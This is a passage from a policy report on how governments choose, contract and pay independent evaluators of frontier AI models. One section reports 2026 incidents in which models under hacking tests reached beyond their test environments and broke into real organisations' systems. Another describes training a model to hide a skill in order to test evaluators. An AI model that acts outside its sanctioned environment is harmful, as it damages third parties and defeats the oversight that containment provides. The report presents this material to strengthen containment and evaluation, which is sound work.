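The finding on repeat visits supports some rotation of staff, though AI evaluators would lose more from it than factory auditors do, because a returning evaluator already knows the developer's complicated systems. Such knowledge helped METR at Anthropic. The funder could require at least one newcomer on each repeat assessment and a new leader every few years. US accounting rules similarly require the lead partner on a company's audit to hand over after five years but allow the firm to stay.

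### When evaluators and developers think alike

Rotation does not help if the newcomers share the views of the people they replace. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns of "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, in a passage that Kalkar and colleagues quote. The two groups share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. According to the paper, this could produce a "monoculture" whose members scrutinise each other's work too gently.

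Such a bias need not favour the developers. Evaluators who all believe that AI systems will soon escape human control may read an ambiguous result as more alarming than it is, and spend little time on fraud or faulty medical advice. Kalkar and colleagues point out that even well-meaning experts can be influenced in what they notice and which evidence they pursue, and that forensic science had to develop safeguards for this reason.

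But hardly anyone else can do the job yet. Finding everything a new model can do takes recent, practical experience, much of which people gain at developers or in the small organisations that test for them. The UK government found that firms which check AI systems struggle to hire people with the right skills, and train many of their auditors themselves because useful courses are scarce or expensive. A funder that excluded everyone with friends at a developer might be left with evaluators who miss dangerous abilities through inexperience, which would be worse than a shared outlook.

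The argument that nobody without ties to AI companies is available is convincing for running the tests, but much weaker for deciding what to test and what the results mean. Biologists, fraud investigators and people who defend hospital networks know a great deal about how harm happens, and many have no ties to AI companies. A funder can require at least one senior team member from outside the AI field, who helps choose the scenarios and may record disagreements in the report. It can ask evaluators to disclose past employers, grants and close personal relationships, but it cannot sensibly police friendships. Paying to train newcomers would gradually enlarge the pool and so weaken the argument that nobody else is available.

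### What accreditation can prove

In many industries, an accreditation body assesses laboratories against a published standard, so buyers do not have to judge a laboratory's competence on their own. International standards bodies have written three standards relevant to AI evaluators.

| Standard | Whom it covers | What a funder could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests |
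| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | Whether the organiser's tests of laboratories are competent, impartial and consistent |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Whether an auditor can check how a company manages its AI |

ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of these standards written specifically for AI, but it concerns a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures. An auditor who meets it may not know how to test whether a model can attack a network. ISO/IEC 17025 is closer to what a funder needs for that kind of testing.

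A proficiency test gives evaluators a problem to which the organiser already knows the answer. For AI, the organiser could train a model to hide a particular skill, give the same model to several evaluators, and compare their reports with the truth. Missing the skill would show that an evaluator could not draw it out. Kalkar and colleagues suggest including such tests in routine work where possible, without telling evaluators which cases are simulated, to see how they normally work. These hidden tests would be difficult to arrange with developers' unreleased models, but easier with models whose weights are public.

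An evaluator can carry out a test perfectly and still draw an unjustified conclusion from it, because the test may not measure what people assume. US nuclear regulators address this by comparing a computer model's predictions about a reactor with experimental data. AI evaluators would need to know, for example, whether models that score well on simulated attacks also do more damage to well-defended companies. Until someone collects such evidence, accreditation will be a better guide to how carefully an evaluator works than to whether its tests predict harm.

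A body may also be excellent at one kind of evaluation and poor at another. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be designated for defined categories of work, so that one approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically test a company's hacking tools. Narrow categories help small specialists qualify for the one thing they do well. But if the categories are too narrow, each may contain only one approved body, leaving the funder with no choice. Approval should also lapse as methods age. A bill introduced in Ohio would let the state withdraw a licence if an evaluator's methods became obsolete. The Illinois audit law, by contrast, calls for "competent" auditors but names no authority to decide who is competent.

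### What to require before validated tests exist

A funder cannot wait for the science to mature, but it can insist on work that others are able to check. Most of these requirements follow proposals by Kalkar and colleagues:

1. Before testing, the evaluator records its question, the exact version of the system, its methods and the evidence it would need to reach a conclusion. It explains any later change.
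2. It gives evidence that its method suits the question. If no reliable method exists, it says so in the report.
3. It records how much time, computing power and expertise it spent on drawing out the model's abilities, so that readers can judge what a failure means.
4. The report separates planned tests from anything the evaluator tried later, since it is easy to find a striking result by trying many things and reporting one.
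5. The findings apply only to the version and conditions tested. A new version needs a fresh review.

Governments can also reasonably require documented quality procedures, in proportion to the evaluator's size. A group of six can write detailed protocols and declare its conflicts of interest, but it does not need a compliance department. Kalkar and colleagues would also make the use of validated methods a condition of designation as such methods become available. The funder should include this requirement in the contract from the start, because an evaluator that has built its business on an older test will be reluctant to drop it.

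### Why the UK started with individuals

The UK roadmap considered whether to check the people, the methods or the firms. It covers the market for checking AI systems of all kinds, which employs an estimated 12,500 people and is much wider than tests of the most powerful models.

Certification shows that a person has learned certain skills. Registration goes further, because an authority assesses people against professional standards they must then follow. The UK government thought that one or both had the most potential in the near term, but that it was too early to set up a regulated professional body. It planned to bring together a group of organisations that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills needed. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors.

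Accreditation of firms would have to wait, because there were too few standards to assess them against, and those were too narrow. Certifying methods also seemed premature. Certification can be slow and expensive, which discourages small firms, and it might suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not. Firms could also be reluctant to improve a method once it was certified.

These are good reasons for a government that is building a market, but they are little help to an official who has to hire an evaluator this year. Certifying individuals also cannot show whether their employer manages conflicts of interest or keeps its test computers secure. California started with organisations, although it will also require AI auditors to register by 2029. A funder can check the organisation now and require individual certification once a credible scheme exists.

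### The test-environment failures of 2026

Irregular, a firm with offices in Israel and the United States, tests AI models' hacking skills for several leading developers. In 2026, models from at least four of these developers reached real organisations' systems during its tests.

Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google says that Gemini stopped each time it realised the companies were real, that it did no harm, and that the behaviour was not a sign of misaligned goals. Even if all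 of that is correct, the last safeguard was the model's own judgement, and Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. The firm's staff had invented a company name that turned out to match a real internet address, and the test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. Some models then mistook the real site for part of the exercise. Irregular says it has fixed the fault and that the developers' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue.

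A government laboratory had a similar failure in the same period. In a test that began on 25 July, UK AISI gave AI agents internet access to make the test more realistic. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the intended limits. The institute had told the agents which systems to attack, but not explicitly how they were allowed to use the internet. Governments should therefore apply the same security requirements to their own testers as to outside firms.

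In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. A funder can put most of these requirements into a contract without waiting for a law.

**Isolation.** Test computers should have no internet access unless the funder and the developer both agree in writing that the test needs it. Irregular argues that some tests are unrealistic without internet access, because real attackers use it. In those cases, the evaluator can route all traffic through a gateway that allows only approved addresses. Before every run, someone who did not build the test environment should try to connect to outside systems from inside it, and check again that invented names do not match real ones. The model's instructions must also be accurate. OpenAI's models had been wrongly told they had no internet access, which made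 it easier for them to mistake a real site for a simulated one.

These checks take time that evaluators often lack. Irregular says it runs thousands of simulations, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The contract should let the evaluator postpone a run that it cannot secure in time, without losing money or its place in the programme.

**Logging.** Anthropic discovered its own incidents only by going back through old records. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed until that week. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of finding any of the six.

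Irregular explains that software cannot easily pick out the dangerous actions in such records, because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. Monitoring connections out of the test environment is much easier, because if a test is supposed to be isolated, any outside connection is a fault, whatever the reason for it. UK AISI caught its incident within three days because its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity about an hour later. Evaluators should have automatic alerts of this kind, a person on duty who can stop the test, and complete logs stored where the model cannot change them.

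**Incident notice.** Google's test took place in May, but Irregular did not notify developers until late July. The public learned of Google's case in September, when *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reported it. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August about activity it had identified on 28 July. A contract could require the evaluator to tell the affected organisation, the developer and the funder within 24 hours of detecting a possible break-in, even if the cause is still unknown. The evaluator should also warn other clients whose models have used the same environment.

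A fuller written notice should follow within a few days, giving the number of incidents, the dates, the probable cause and whether the activity has stopped. The Record pointed out that Irregular's post about its findings did not give the total number of incidents. The firm had timed the post to follow its customers' statements. A confidentiality clause should never delay a warning to a company whose systems a model has broken into, even if waiting would be courteous to customers.

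**Liability.** A contract between a government and an evaluator cannot authorise an attack on a third party's computers, so it must settle who pays if one happens. Each party could be liable for what it controls: the evaluator for the test environment, the developer for the model version and settings it supplies, and the funder for any risky conditions it requires. The evaluator should carry insurance, but a small non-profit may be unable to buy enough. The government could cover losses above a fixed amount if the evaluator followed the security rules.

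A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That protection makes sense when a developer sues over an honest but critical report. But if it also covered damage done during a test, a company exposed to attack by an evaluator's carelessness might have nobody to sue. Lawmakers should limit the protection to what evaluators report.

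### How the Pentagon approves security assessors

The US Defense Department has had to decide which private firms it trusts to judge other companies' security. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), approved assessors check whether defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The department began adding CMMC requirements to contracts in November 2025.

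Several of its rules would suit AI evaluators. Before a firm can assess others, its own computer systems must pass a government assessment against the same requirements. Its assessors must undergo background checks and have a set amount of experience. At least two certified people carry out each assessment, and another certified person from outside the team reviews its quality. Nobody may assess a company they helped prepare for assessment in the previous three years.

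The scheme also has weaknesses that an AI programme should avoid. Contractors choose and pay their own assessors. When the department introduced the requirement, it had approved only dozens of assessment firms, although tens of thousands of companies were expected to need an assessment. AI has fewer developers to evaluate but also far fewer evaluators, so a government that copied all the entry rules at once might approve almost nobody. A government could instead grant provisional approval for low-risk tests and reserve the full requirements for work on unreleased models or dangerous abilities.

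CMMC assessors also have the great advantage of 110 published security requirements to check contractors against. Those requirements deal mainly with keeping intruders out and protecting information. An AI evaluator needs that protection too, because someone could steal an unreleased model from it, but it must also stop the model from getting out of the test environment. Before approving an evaluator to run hacking tests, a government could have its own specialists try to reach the internet from inside that environment.

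## Running the selection

Once a funder has written its requirements, it publishes them, rejects bidders that fail the basic ones, asks the others how they would do the work, checks for conflicts of interest and scores the bids. It then awards the contract, gives its reasons and hears any challenge. Officials who already know most of the candidates may be tempted to skip publishing the requirements, as a US agency apparently planned to do in 2023.

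### The letter to NIST

On 14 December 2023, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote with several colleagues to the director of NIST, which was setting up its AI Safety Institute (later CAISI). They wanted to know how the institute would fund outside organisations and oversee the money, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023).

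According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff told the committee's staff on 2 November that they intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. Lucas's spokesperson said there was no apparent competition, public posting or notice of a funding opportunity. NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting about the institute on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The letter also cited a report on AI and biosecurity by RAND, a think tank, as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

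NIST said it was exploring a competitive process but had not made any decisions. AIPressRoom reported that a NIST spokesperson confirmed the agency had received the letter and promised a reply "through the appropriate channels". On 19 December, NIST publicly asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted this.

This account does not show that the two groups were poor choices. The complaint about peer review is weaker than the one about competition, because academic review can take months and a government may need a finding sooner. But without a public notice, no other group could show that it would do the work better, and Congress had only a private conversation to rely on.

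A full competition takes time. When NIST held one for a semiconductor research institute, it published the opportunity in May 2024, ran two main phases, began negotiating in November and made the award in January 2025. Lofgren and Stevens (2025) wrote that the process was, as far as they knew, methodical and fair, and that the complaints Congress heard were about how long it took. Eight months is acceptable for founding an institute, but far too long for choosing someone to test a model due for release next month.

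### Publishing the need and setting the gates

The EU AI Office's 2025 tender for help with AI safety shows how specific a published need can be. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a contract notice named after the law it serves, divides the work into six lots, which are parts that bidders can win separately. Five cover one type of risk each:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
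- hacking;
- loss of human control over AI;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI.

The sixth lot pays for software and cloud computing to test AI agents on all kinds of tasks. For each type of risk, the contractor runs workshops to work out how harm could happen and what level of risk should cause concern. It then builds tests that only the Commission may use, adds suitable public ones, and writes a standard procedure and reporting template. It also carries out complex evaluations on request and briefs the AI Office regularly. The whole tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

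A funder should publish its budget, timetable, scoring criteria and draft contract along with the tasks. It should also tell all bidders what access to the model it has secured. Otherwise a bidder with contacts at the developer may know that access will last two weeks and plan for that, while its competitors plan for two months.

Gates are requirements that a bidder either meets or fails, such as having a secure test environment or no disqualifying financial ties. They should cover only what is essential to the work, because each one further reduces an already small number of eligible bidders. When the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights sought advice on AI, it set two minimum profiles for the experts but sensibly allowed one person to fill both, so a very small organisation could qualify (FRA, 2025).

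### Asking for a test plan

Past reports show only what a bidder's staff could do when they wrote them, so the funder also asks for a test plan to see how the people now on offer would approach this job. It gives every bidder that passed the gates the same short brief, such as finding out whether a model could help a beginner break into a hospital's network. Each bidder explains what it would measure, how it would draw out the model's abilities, what result would change its mind and what it would be unable to establish. The last answer is often the most revealing, because a bidder that admits no limits either has not thought about them or is hiding them.

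The funder can also ask for a sample of the work. The UK's science department (DSIT), which ran UK AISI at the time, and its local government ministry (MHCLG) did this in a competition for planning software. Their *Procurement Specific Questionnaire for AI-Augmented Planning Decisions Tender* (2025) includes a "demo build". An AI evaluator could run a small test on a model with public weights. The funder should pay two or three finalists a fixed fee to do this, because unpaid trials favour large firms that can spare the staff. It should also promise not to pass one bidder's ideas to another.

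### Conflicts among bidders and judges

In a small field, the people who understand a bid may well work for one of the bidders. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, leads the consortium that won the EU's lot on weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. An official choosing someone to judge the bids for that lot would have had to avoid the staff of all six. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, and SecureBio already had a contract with the US testing centre for similar work (SecureBio, 2026).

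The funder should choose more judges than it needs, because some may have to leave over ties to bidders. Judges should declare any such ties as soon as they learn who has bid, before they read any bids. A judge with a tie to one bidder should leave the whole competition, because they could help that bidder by marking down its rivals. Replacements can come from other governments' testing institutes, or from the fields of biology, network defence and statistics.

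The buyer should also check for links between bidders, who should disclose any shared subcontractors, owners or donors, and any part they played in writing the specification. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models before winning the work on sociotechnical risks. Such experience is a legitimate strength, but the bidder also learns what the buyer wants. The buyer can reduce this advantage by giving all bidders the reports and data from the earlier job.

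### Scoring the bids

In an invented competition, three bidders, A, B and C, apply to test a model's hacking skills. C's test computers have an open connection to the internet, so C fails the security gate and nobody scores its bid. The judges score A and B out of 100 on four criteria. The table shows two sets of weights that the funder might have chosen.

| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
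|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 90 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Staff | 80 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Independence | 50 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Price | 60 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Weighted total | | | A 75, B 75.25 | A 79, B 73.25 |

Each score is multiplied by its weight, and the sum is divided by 100. With the first weights, A gets 36 points for method, 20 for staff, 10 for independence and 9 for price, a total of 75. B gets 28, 18.75, 18 and 10.5, and wins by a quarter of a point. If ten points of weight move from independence to method, A wins by 5.75 points.

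Both sets of weights look reasonable, so an official who had already read the bids could pick the winner by picking the weights, and nobody could tell from the result. The funder should publish the weights with the invitation to bid and not change them afterwards.

A's excellent method also makes up for its poor score on independence. That is a mistake, because readers who doubt that an evaluator was free to report its findings will doubt the results of even its best tests. A minimum independence score of 60 would exclude A under any weighting. There is no established threshold to copy. In mid-2026 the European Commission was still gathering experts' views on independence and qualification standards for evaluators hired by developers. The funder has to choose a minimum score, describe what a bidder must show to reach it, and decide beforehand whether to accept a competition with only one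 bidder left.

Price needs its own scoring rule. Many buyers give the cheapest bid 100 points and score the others in proportion. If C asked for £420,000, B for £600,000 and A for £700,000, this formula gives B 70 points and A 60, as in the table. But C is out of the competition, and if its price no longer counts, B becomes the cheapest with 100 points, A gets about 86, and B's lead with the first weights grows from 0.25 to about 0.9. Scoring prices against a published budget avoids this problem because each bid's score no longer depends on the other bids.

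Weights vary between contracts. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives 70 for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value (wider benefits to society) in choosing a partner to help UK AISI test models' hacking and autonomous abilities. The Publications Office of the EU's *Provision of Consultancy on Implementation plan to establish coordinating regulator/Authority* gives 80 for quality and 20 for cost in a €60,000 contract that KPMG's Dublin office won. Neither lists independence as a separate criterion. The buyers may have considered it under quality or at a pass/fail gate, but a separate criterion would let outsiders see how much it counted.

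### How far judges agree

Research on grant applications suggests that another panel might not score the bids the same way, so B's quarter-point lead may not be a good reason to prefer it.

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues, 2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. Reviewers also gave different scores when they listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, some after revision, so the reviewers were trying to distinguish among good proposals.

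Panels choose more reliably when bids vary more in quality. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, studied 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder. They recalculated the results many times, allowing for random variation in panel members' scores. They found that 61% of the proposals never won funding, 9% always did, and 29% sometimes did. A panel can therefore be fairly reliable at rejecting weak bids and recognising outstanding ones, yet choose almost by chance among those in between.

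Nobody appears to have repeated these studies with bids from AI evaluators. Judges might agree more about these bids, since some of the evidence, such as staff experience, is easier to check than the promise of a research idea. But experts disagree about which AI tests measure anything useful.

A narrow lead may reflect only chance differences in the judges' scores. Suppose five judges score each bid and their totals typically differ from the average by about 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average of five scores is uncertain by about 4.5 points (10 divided by the square root of 5), and the gap between two such averages by about 6.3. B's lead of 0.25 and A's lead of 5.75 are both smaller than that, so neither set of weights produces a clear winner.

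Using more judges would make the scores less uncertain, but it takes four times as many to halve the uncertainty. Written descriptions of what earns a 50, a 70 or a 90 would also help, and they cost less. Judges should score alone before they meet, so that the most senior person does not sway the others' scores. The funder should keep the first scores and the reasons for any changes.

The funder can also announce how close bids must be to count as tied, and how it will break the tie. It might choose the more independent bidder, set a second trial task or divide the work. For research grants, it could draw lots among the applications that are good enough, as the British Academy has done with some small grants. The rule must be part of the published award method. Otherwise, a bidder that came first by a quarter of a point would have good grounds to complain.

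### Reasons and challenges

Each losing bidder should receive its own scores, the winner's scores and a short explanation of the difference on each criterion. The public needs less detail, but should learn who won, how many bodies bid, what the contract is worth and what the criteria were. The notice for UK AISI's testing partner meets most of this standard. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and chose Rethink Priorities UK. But the contract was worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate, and DSIT gave no reason for the increase. A higher estimate might have attracted other bidders or different bids.

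Losing bidders need time to object before the contract begins. The UK usually requires a standstill of eight working days, during which the buyer may not sign. A bidder can sue in the High Court, and a claim started in that period normally blocks signing until the court or the parties resolve it. In the United States, a losing bidder for a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide. The office generally does not hear complaints about grants, so a group passed over for grants like those NIST was planning would have had much less recourse.

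These periods are long for AI testing. A funder can shorten the delay by settling challenges when it approves a group of evaluators, before there is a particular model to test, and by having an official from outside the programme answer simpler complaints within a few days.

### When a direct award is defensible

A direct award gives a contract to a chosen body without competition. The two good reasons to use one are that only one body can do the work and that the need is too urgent for even a short competition. Three UK awards show how much explanations of the first reason can vary.

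| Work and supplier | Value before tax | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the International AI Safety Report: Mila, a research institute in Montreal | £720,000 | The writers must answer to the report's chair, who is from Mila; Mila has the expertise; the work repeats an earlier job |
| Reviewing UK AISI's methods of assessing risk: SaferAI | £63,542.92 | No competition, for technical reasons |
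| Running a Centre for AI Measurement for four years: the National Physical Laboratory | £10.5 million | No competition, for technical reasons, and no reasonable alternative |

DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) gives by far the fullest explanation. Ministers had extended Yoshua Bengio's term as chair of the report by a year. DSIT argued that the report's writers had to be directly accountable to him, and that only a contract with his institute could ensure this. It announced its intention in April and its decision on 19 May, then held the contract open to challenge until 29 May.

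The explanation is candid, but it does not fully prove that Mila was the only option. Another organisation could have employed the writers under a contract that made them answer to Bengio. Mila's large number of researchers shows that it was well qualified but does not rule out other organisations. Continuity is the better argument, since Mila had already delivered two editions and the next was due within a year. Ministers settled the matter when they chose the chair, which they did without a competition. DSIT recorded that it had assessed conflicts of interest but did not publish the assessment. Publishing it would have helped readers, because the chair chooses the writers whom his own institute is paid to employ.

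The other two explanations give readers almost no information. In DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the explanation for hiring SaferAI merely repeats the legal ground. This contract needed a better explanation because UK AISI was hiring SaferAI to judge AISI's own methods, and an institute that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. DSIT also named itself as the reviewer of any challenge. The contract was too small to justify a long competition, but DSIT could have written an extra paragraph of explanation in an hour.

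DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) justifies the largest award in a single sentence. The National Physical Laboratory is the UK's national measurement institute, so the case for choosing it may well have been convincing. DSIT could have made that case by naming the equipment, staff or legal role that universities and testing firms lacked.

Urgency needs stricter limits as a reason for a direct award, because officials can create it by starting late. UK law allows a direct award on this ground only if the buyer neither caused the urgency nor could have foreseen it. A sudden discovery, such as finding that a model has begun attacking real hospitals, can justify a direct award, but a developer's announcement of a new model cannot, because officials can foresee that more models will come.

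For any direct award, the official should record the following before signing:

1. the work needed, the date by which the government needs it and the decision that depends on it;
2. which other bodies the department considered, how it looked for them and why each was unsuitable;
3. the chosen body's ties to developers, ministers and the officials making the award;
4. how the department checked that the price was fair;
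5. who approved the award, who argued against it and why;
6. when the contract ends, and when a competition for any further work will begin.

The contract should cover no more than the emergency or the unique skill requires. If only one laboratory has the equipment for a test, for example, the department can pay it for that test and hold a competition for the analysis.

### Sharing work among several bodies

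A funder that expects a series of evaluations can approve several bodies and divide the work among them.

| Method | What the funder gains | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation: bodies take turns | No body becomes indispensable | Each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems; developers can predict who comes next |
| Random assignment | Neither officials nor developers can pick a friendly evaluator | A poor match between the evaluator's skills and the task |
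| Framework contract: approved bodies agree terms in advance and compete for each job | Much faster awards | Bodies that were not ready at the start may be shut out for years |
| Money reserved for new entrants | A larger field in future | Weaker work at first, and more supervision |

The Gujarat audits are the best reason to consider random assignment, although random assignment was only one part of the system that improved them. For AI, the funder would draw lots only among bodies approved for the relevant type of risk, so that biologists are not assigned to test a model's hacking skills. If only two bodies are approved for a risk, the draw gives little protection from a developer that is on good terms with both.

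Frameworks suit the short notice that developers give. UK AISI hired its testing partner through a related arrangement, a government purchasing system for AI services that new suppliers can join at any time. Purchases under these arrangements, known as call-offs, can still be slow. Bidding to translate the International AI Safety Report closed on 4 August 2025, and the contract was awarded on 11 September (Contracts Finder, 2025). A framework for urgent AI tests would need to require bids within two or three days and a decision the day after.

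Kalkar and colleagues describe a 2026 Connecticut law that lets the state select up to five expert-led bodies for a pilot that assesses AI systems against standards set by the state. Five bodies are enough for the state to compare their work, but only if some of them test the same system.

Changing evaluators frequently wastes knowledge, since a new one may spend half of a two-week test finding out where the logs are and which safeguards failed before. Competition also brings fewer benefits when only two or three bodies are competent, because the same specialists may move to whichever one wins.

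The funder can keep some of this knowledge itself. The Commission's tender requires tests that are private to the Commission, a common reporting template and shared software for testing agents. If a contractor leaves after three years, its successor can start with these. The funder still loses what the first team knew but never wrote down, so the contract should pay for the old and new teams to work together for a few weeks.

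Splitting the work into smaller contracts might attract more bidders, but it might also leave each contractor unable to keep a specialist on staff between jobs. The EU's €9.08 million averages about €1.5 million per lot, or roughly €500,000 a year if every lot runs for three years, as the weapons lot does. Six organisations share the work on that lot.

A reasonable compromise for regular testing is to give one body a main contract for two or three years, assign perhaps a quarter of the evaluations at random to other approved bodies, and set aside a tenth of the budget for newcomers. These shares are a matter of judgement. Newcomers could begin with models whose weights are public, because mistakes there do less harm and other groups can repeat the tests. The government should reopen the main contract to competition on a date fixed at the start, while the other bodies still have enough work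 and staff to make a serious bid.

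## Setting milestones, payments and reports

After choosing an evaluator, a funder must decide what to pay for, when to pay, and how to follow the work between payments. Most contracts do this through milestones. The wording of these milestones matters because even an independent evaluator has wages to pay and will prioritize whatever earns the next payment.

### What makes a good milestone

Reaching a milestone should be within the evaluator's control, and someone else should be able to check whether the evaluator has reached it. The payment should not depend on what the evaluator finds. Many milestones that sound reasonable fail to meet one of these conditions.

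| Weak milestone | What goes wrong | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Make good progress on the biology tests | Nobody can say whether the evaluator has reached it | Deliver 200 questions with answers, checked by two biologists from outside the team |
| Test the new model by June | The developer decides when the model is available | Have the test ready by June and run it within 15 working days of getting access |
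| Confirm that the safeguards work | Only one answer earns the money | Make the agreed attempts to defeat the safeguards and hand over the records |
| Find ten weaknesses | The evaluator fills the list with trivial ones | Search for the agreed number of days and report the result, even if it is nothing |
| Get the developer to fix the flaws | The developer may refuse, or fix only the easy ones | Describe each flaw and the evidence that would show it had gone |

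Kalkar and colleagues suggest paying evaluators when they finish collecting data, when they deliver a package of evidence that others can inspect, and when they submit the final assessment. The payer would accept the work if certified evaluators had done it and had followed the approved plan, documenting and justifying any changes. Evaluators would never earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Until credible certificates exist, an official can check that the people who did the work are those named in the contract. These checks don't require an opinion on the findings, so the department can have someone with no stake in the policy approve payments.

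Funders should not pay evaluators for each failure they find, because evaluators would then earn nothing by reporting that a long search found little. Many software companies do pay outsiders a "bug bounty" for every flaw they report. This works well when the aim is to collect flaws and the company can confirm each one, but it is a poor way to find out how safe a system is overall. A funder that wants both can run a bounty separately and keep it out of the evaluator's fee.

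An evaluator can miss even a well-written milestone if the developer refuses access. If the funder then withholds payment, the evaluator bears the cost of the developer's refusal and learns to ask for less access next time. The funder should therefore accept a finding of insufficient evidence as meeting the milestone, as long as the evaluator shows what it asked for, when and why, and how the refusal limited its conclusions. The funder can move any unused days to another test so that it does not pay people to wait.

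The funder also needs a deadline. It might have 15 working days to accept the work or list what is missing, after which the payment falls due automatically. Otherwise an official who dislikes a finding could delay payment by repeatedly asking for clarification.

### Paying for effort, output or outcome

A funder can pay for effort, usually at a daily rate, or for an output, such as a completed set of tests. It can also pay for an outcome, meaning a change in the world such as a safer model or a better decision by a minister.

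A daily rate suits an open-ended search for dangers, because nobody knows in advance how long the search will take, but it gives the evaluator no reason to finish. A fixed price for a report encourages speed, but sometimes also thin work. Payment for outcomes means taxpayers pay only for success, but it makes the evaluator's pay depend on decisions it doesn't control, such as whether a developer repairs its model or a minister acts. An adviser paid whenever the government adopted its recommendations would also earn most by recommending what ministers already intended to do.

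In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why paying for results can make work worse even when the results are easy to measure. With a single measure of performance, pay in their model is β + αx, where β is a fixed sum, x is the measure and α is the rate paid per unit. The measure depends on both effort and luck. To the worker, the contract is worth the expected pay, minus the cost of effort, minus ½rα²σ², the cost of bearing risk, where r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. The cost of risk rises in proportion to σ² and quadruples when the rate doubles, so it is expensive to reward a measure that depends heavily on luck.

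The more important result is that rewarding the tasks a funder can measure can draw effort away from those it cannot. Suppose an evaluator has 100 days to divide between running standard tests, which the funder can count, and looking for dangers that nobody has listed, which it cannot. A day of either is equally tiring. If each completed test earns a bonus, each day spent searching costs the evaluator money, and even a small bonus can shift all the effort to the standard tests. With a fixed fee, the evaluator gains nothing by neglecting the search. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare this to paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

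A fixed fee works only if evaluators will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Most probably will, out of professional pride and the hope of another contract, but the funder still has to check that they do.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A funder could pay one team a price per run for standard tests and another a fixed monthly fee to search for new dangers. The drawback is that the first team may see something strange and have no reason to follow it up, so the contract should give the second team the first team's records.

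### Payment by results in public services

Governments have tried paying for outcomes in job counselling, housing support and drug treatment. *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) reports one of the largest experiments, which covered 43,977 recently unemployed people in France. A computer randomly assigned each person to the usual service, an intensive programme run by the public employment service, or a similar programme run by private firms. Advisers in both intensive programmes handled at most 40 people each, compared with about 120 in the usual service.

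The private firms received 30% of their fee when someone enrolled, 35% if the person found a job within six months, and the last 35% if the person was still employed six months later. The full fee was between €3,000 and €3,947. The public programme cost about €657 per person.

After six months, the public programme had raised the share of participants who left unemployment for a job by 10.2 percentage points, and the private one had raised it by 4.5 points. Without either programme, the share would have been about 20%. The public programme also cut the time people spent on benefits by 18 days, while the private one made no difference. The gap between the two programmes is uncertain, because it was statistically weak at six months and much smaller after a year.

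The private programme helped the most employable people least, whereas the public one helped people about equally. One would expect this if firms gave little attention to clients who would probably find work anyway, and then collected the fee for them. However, the experiment compared two kinds of organisation as well as two ways of paying them. Behaghel and colleagues think some of the firms may also have been less skilled at counselling, and note that the firms' advisers did not penalise people who failed to look for work.

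An AI evaluator paid for each flaw that a developer repaired would similarly be tempted to concentrate on flaws the developer was going to repair anyway.

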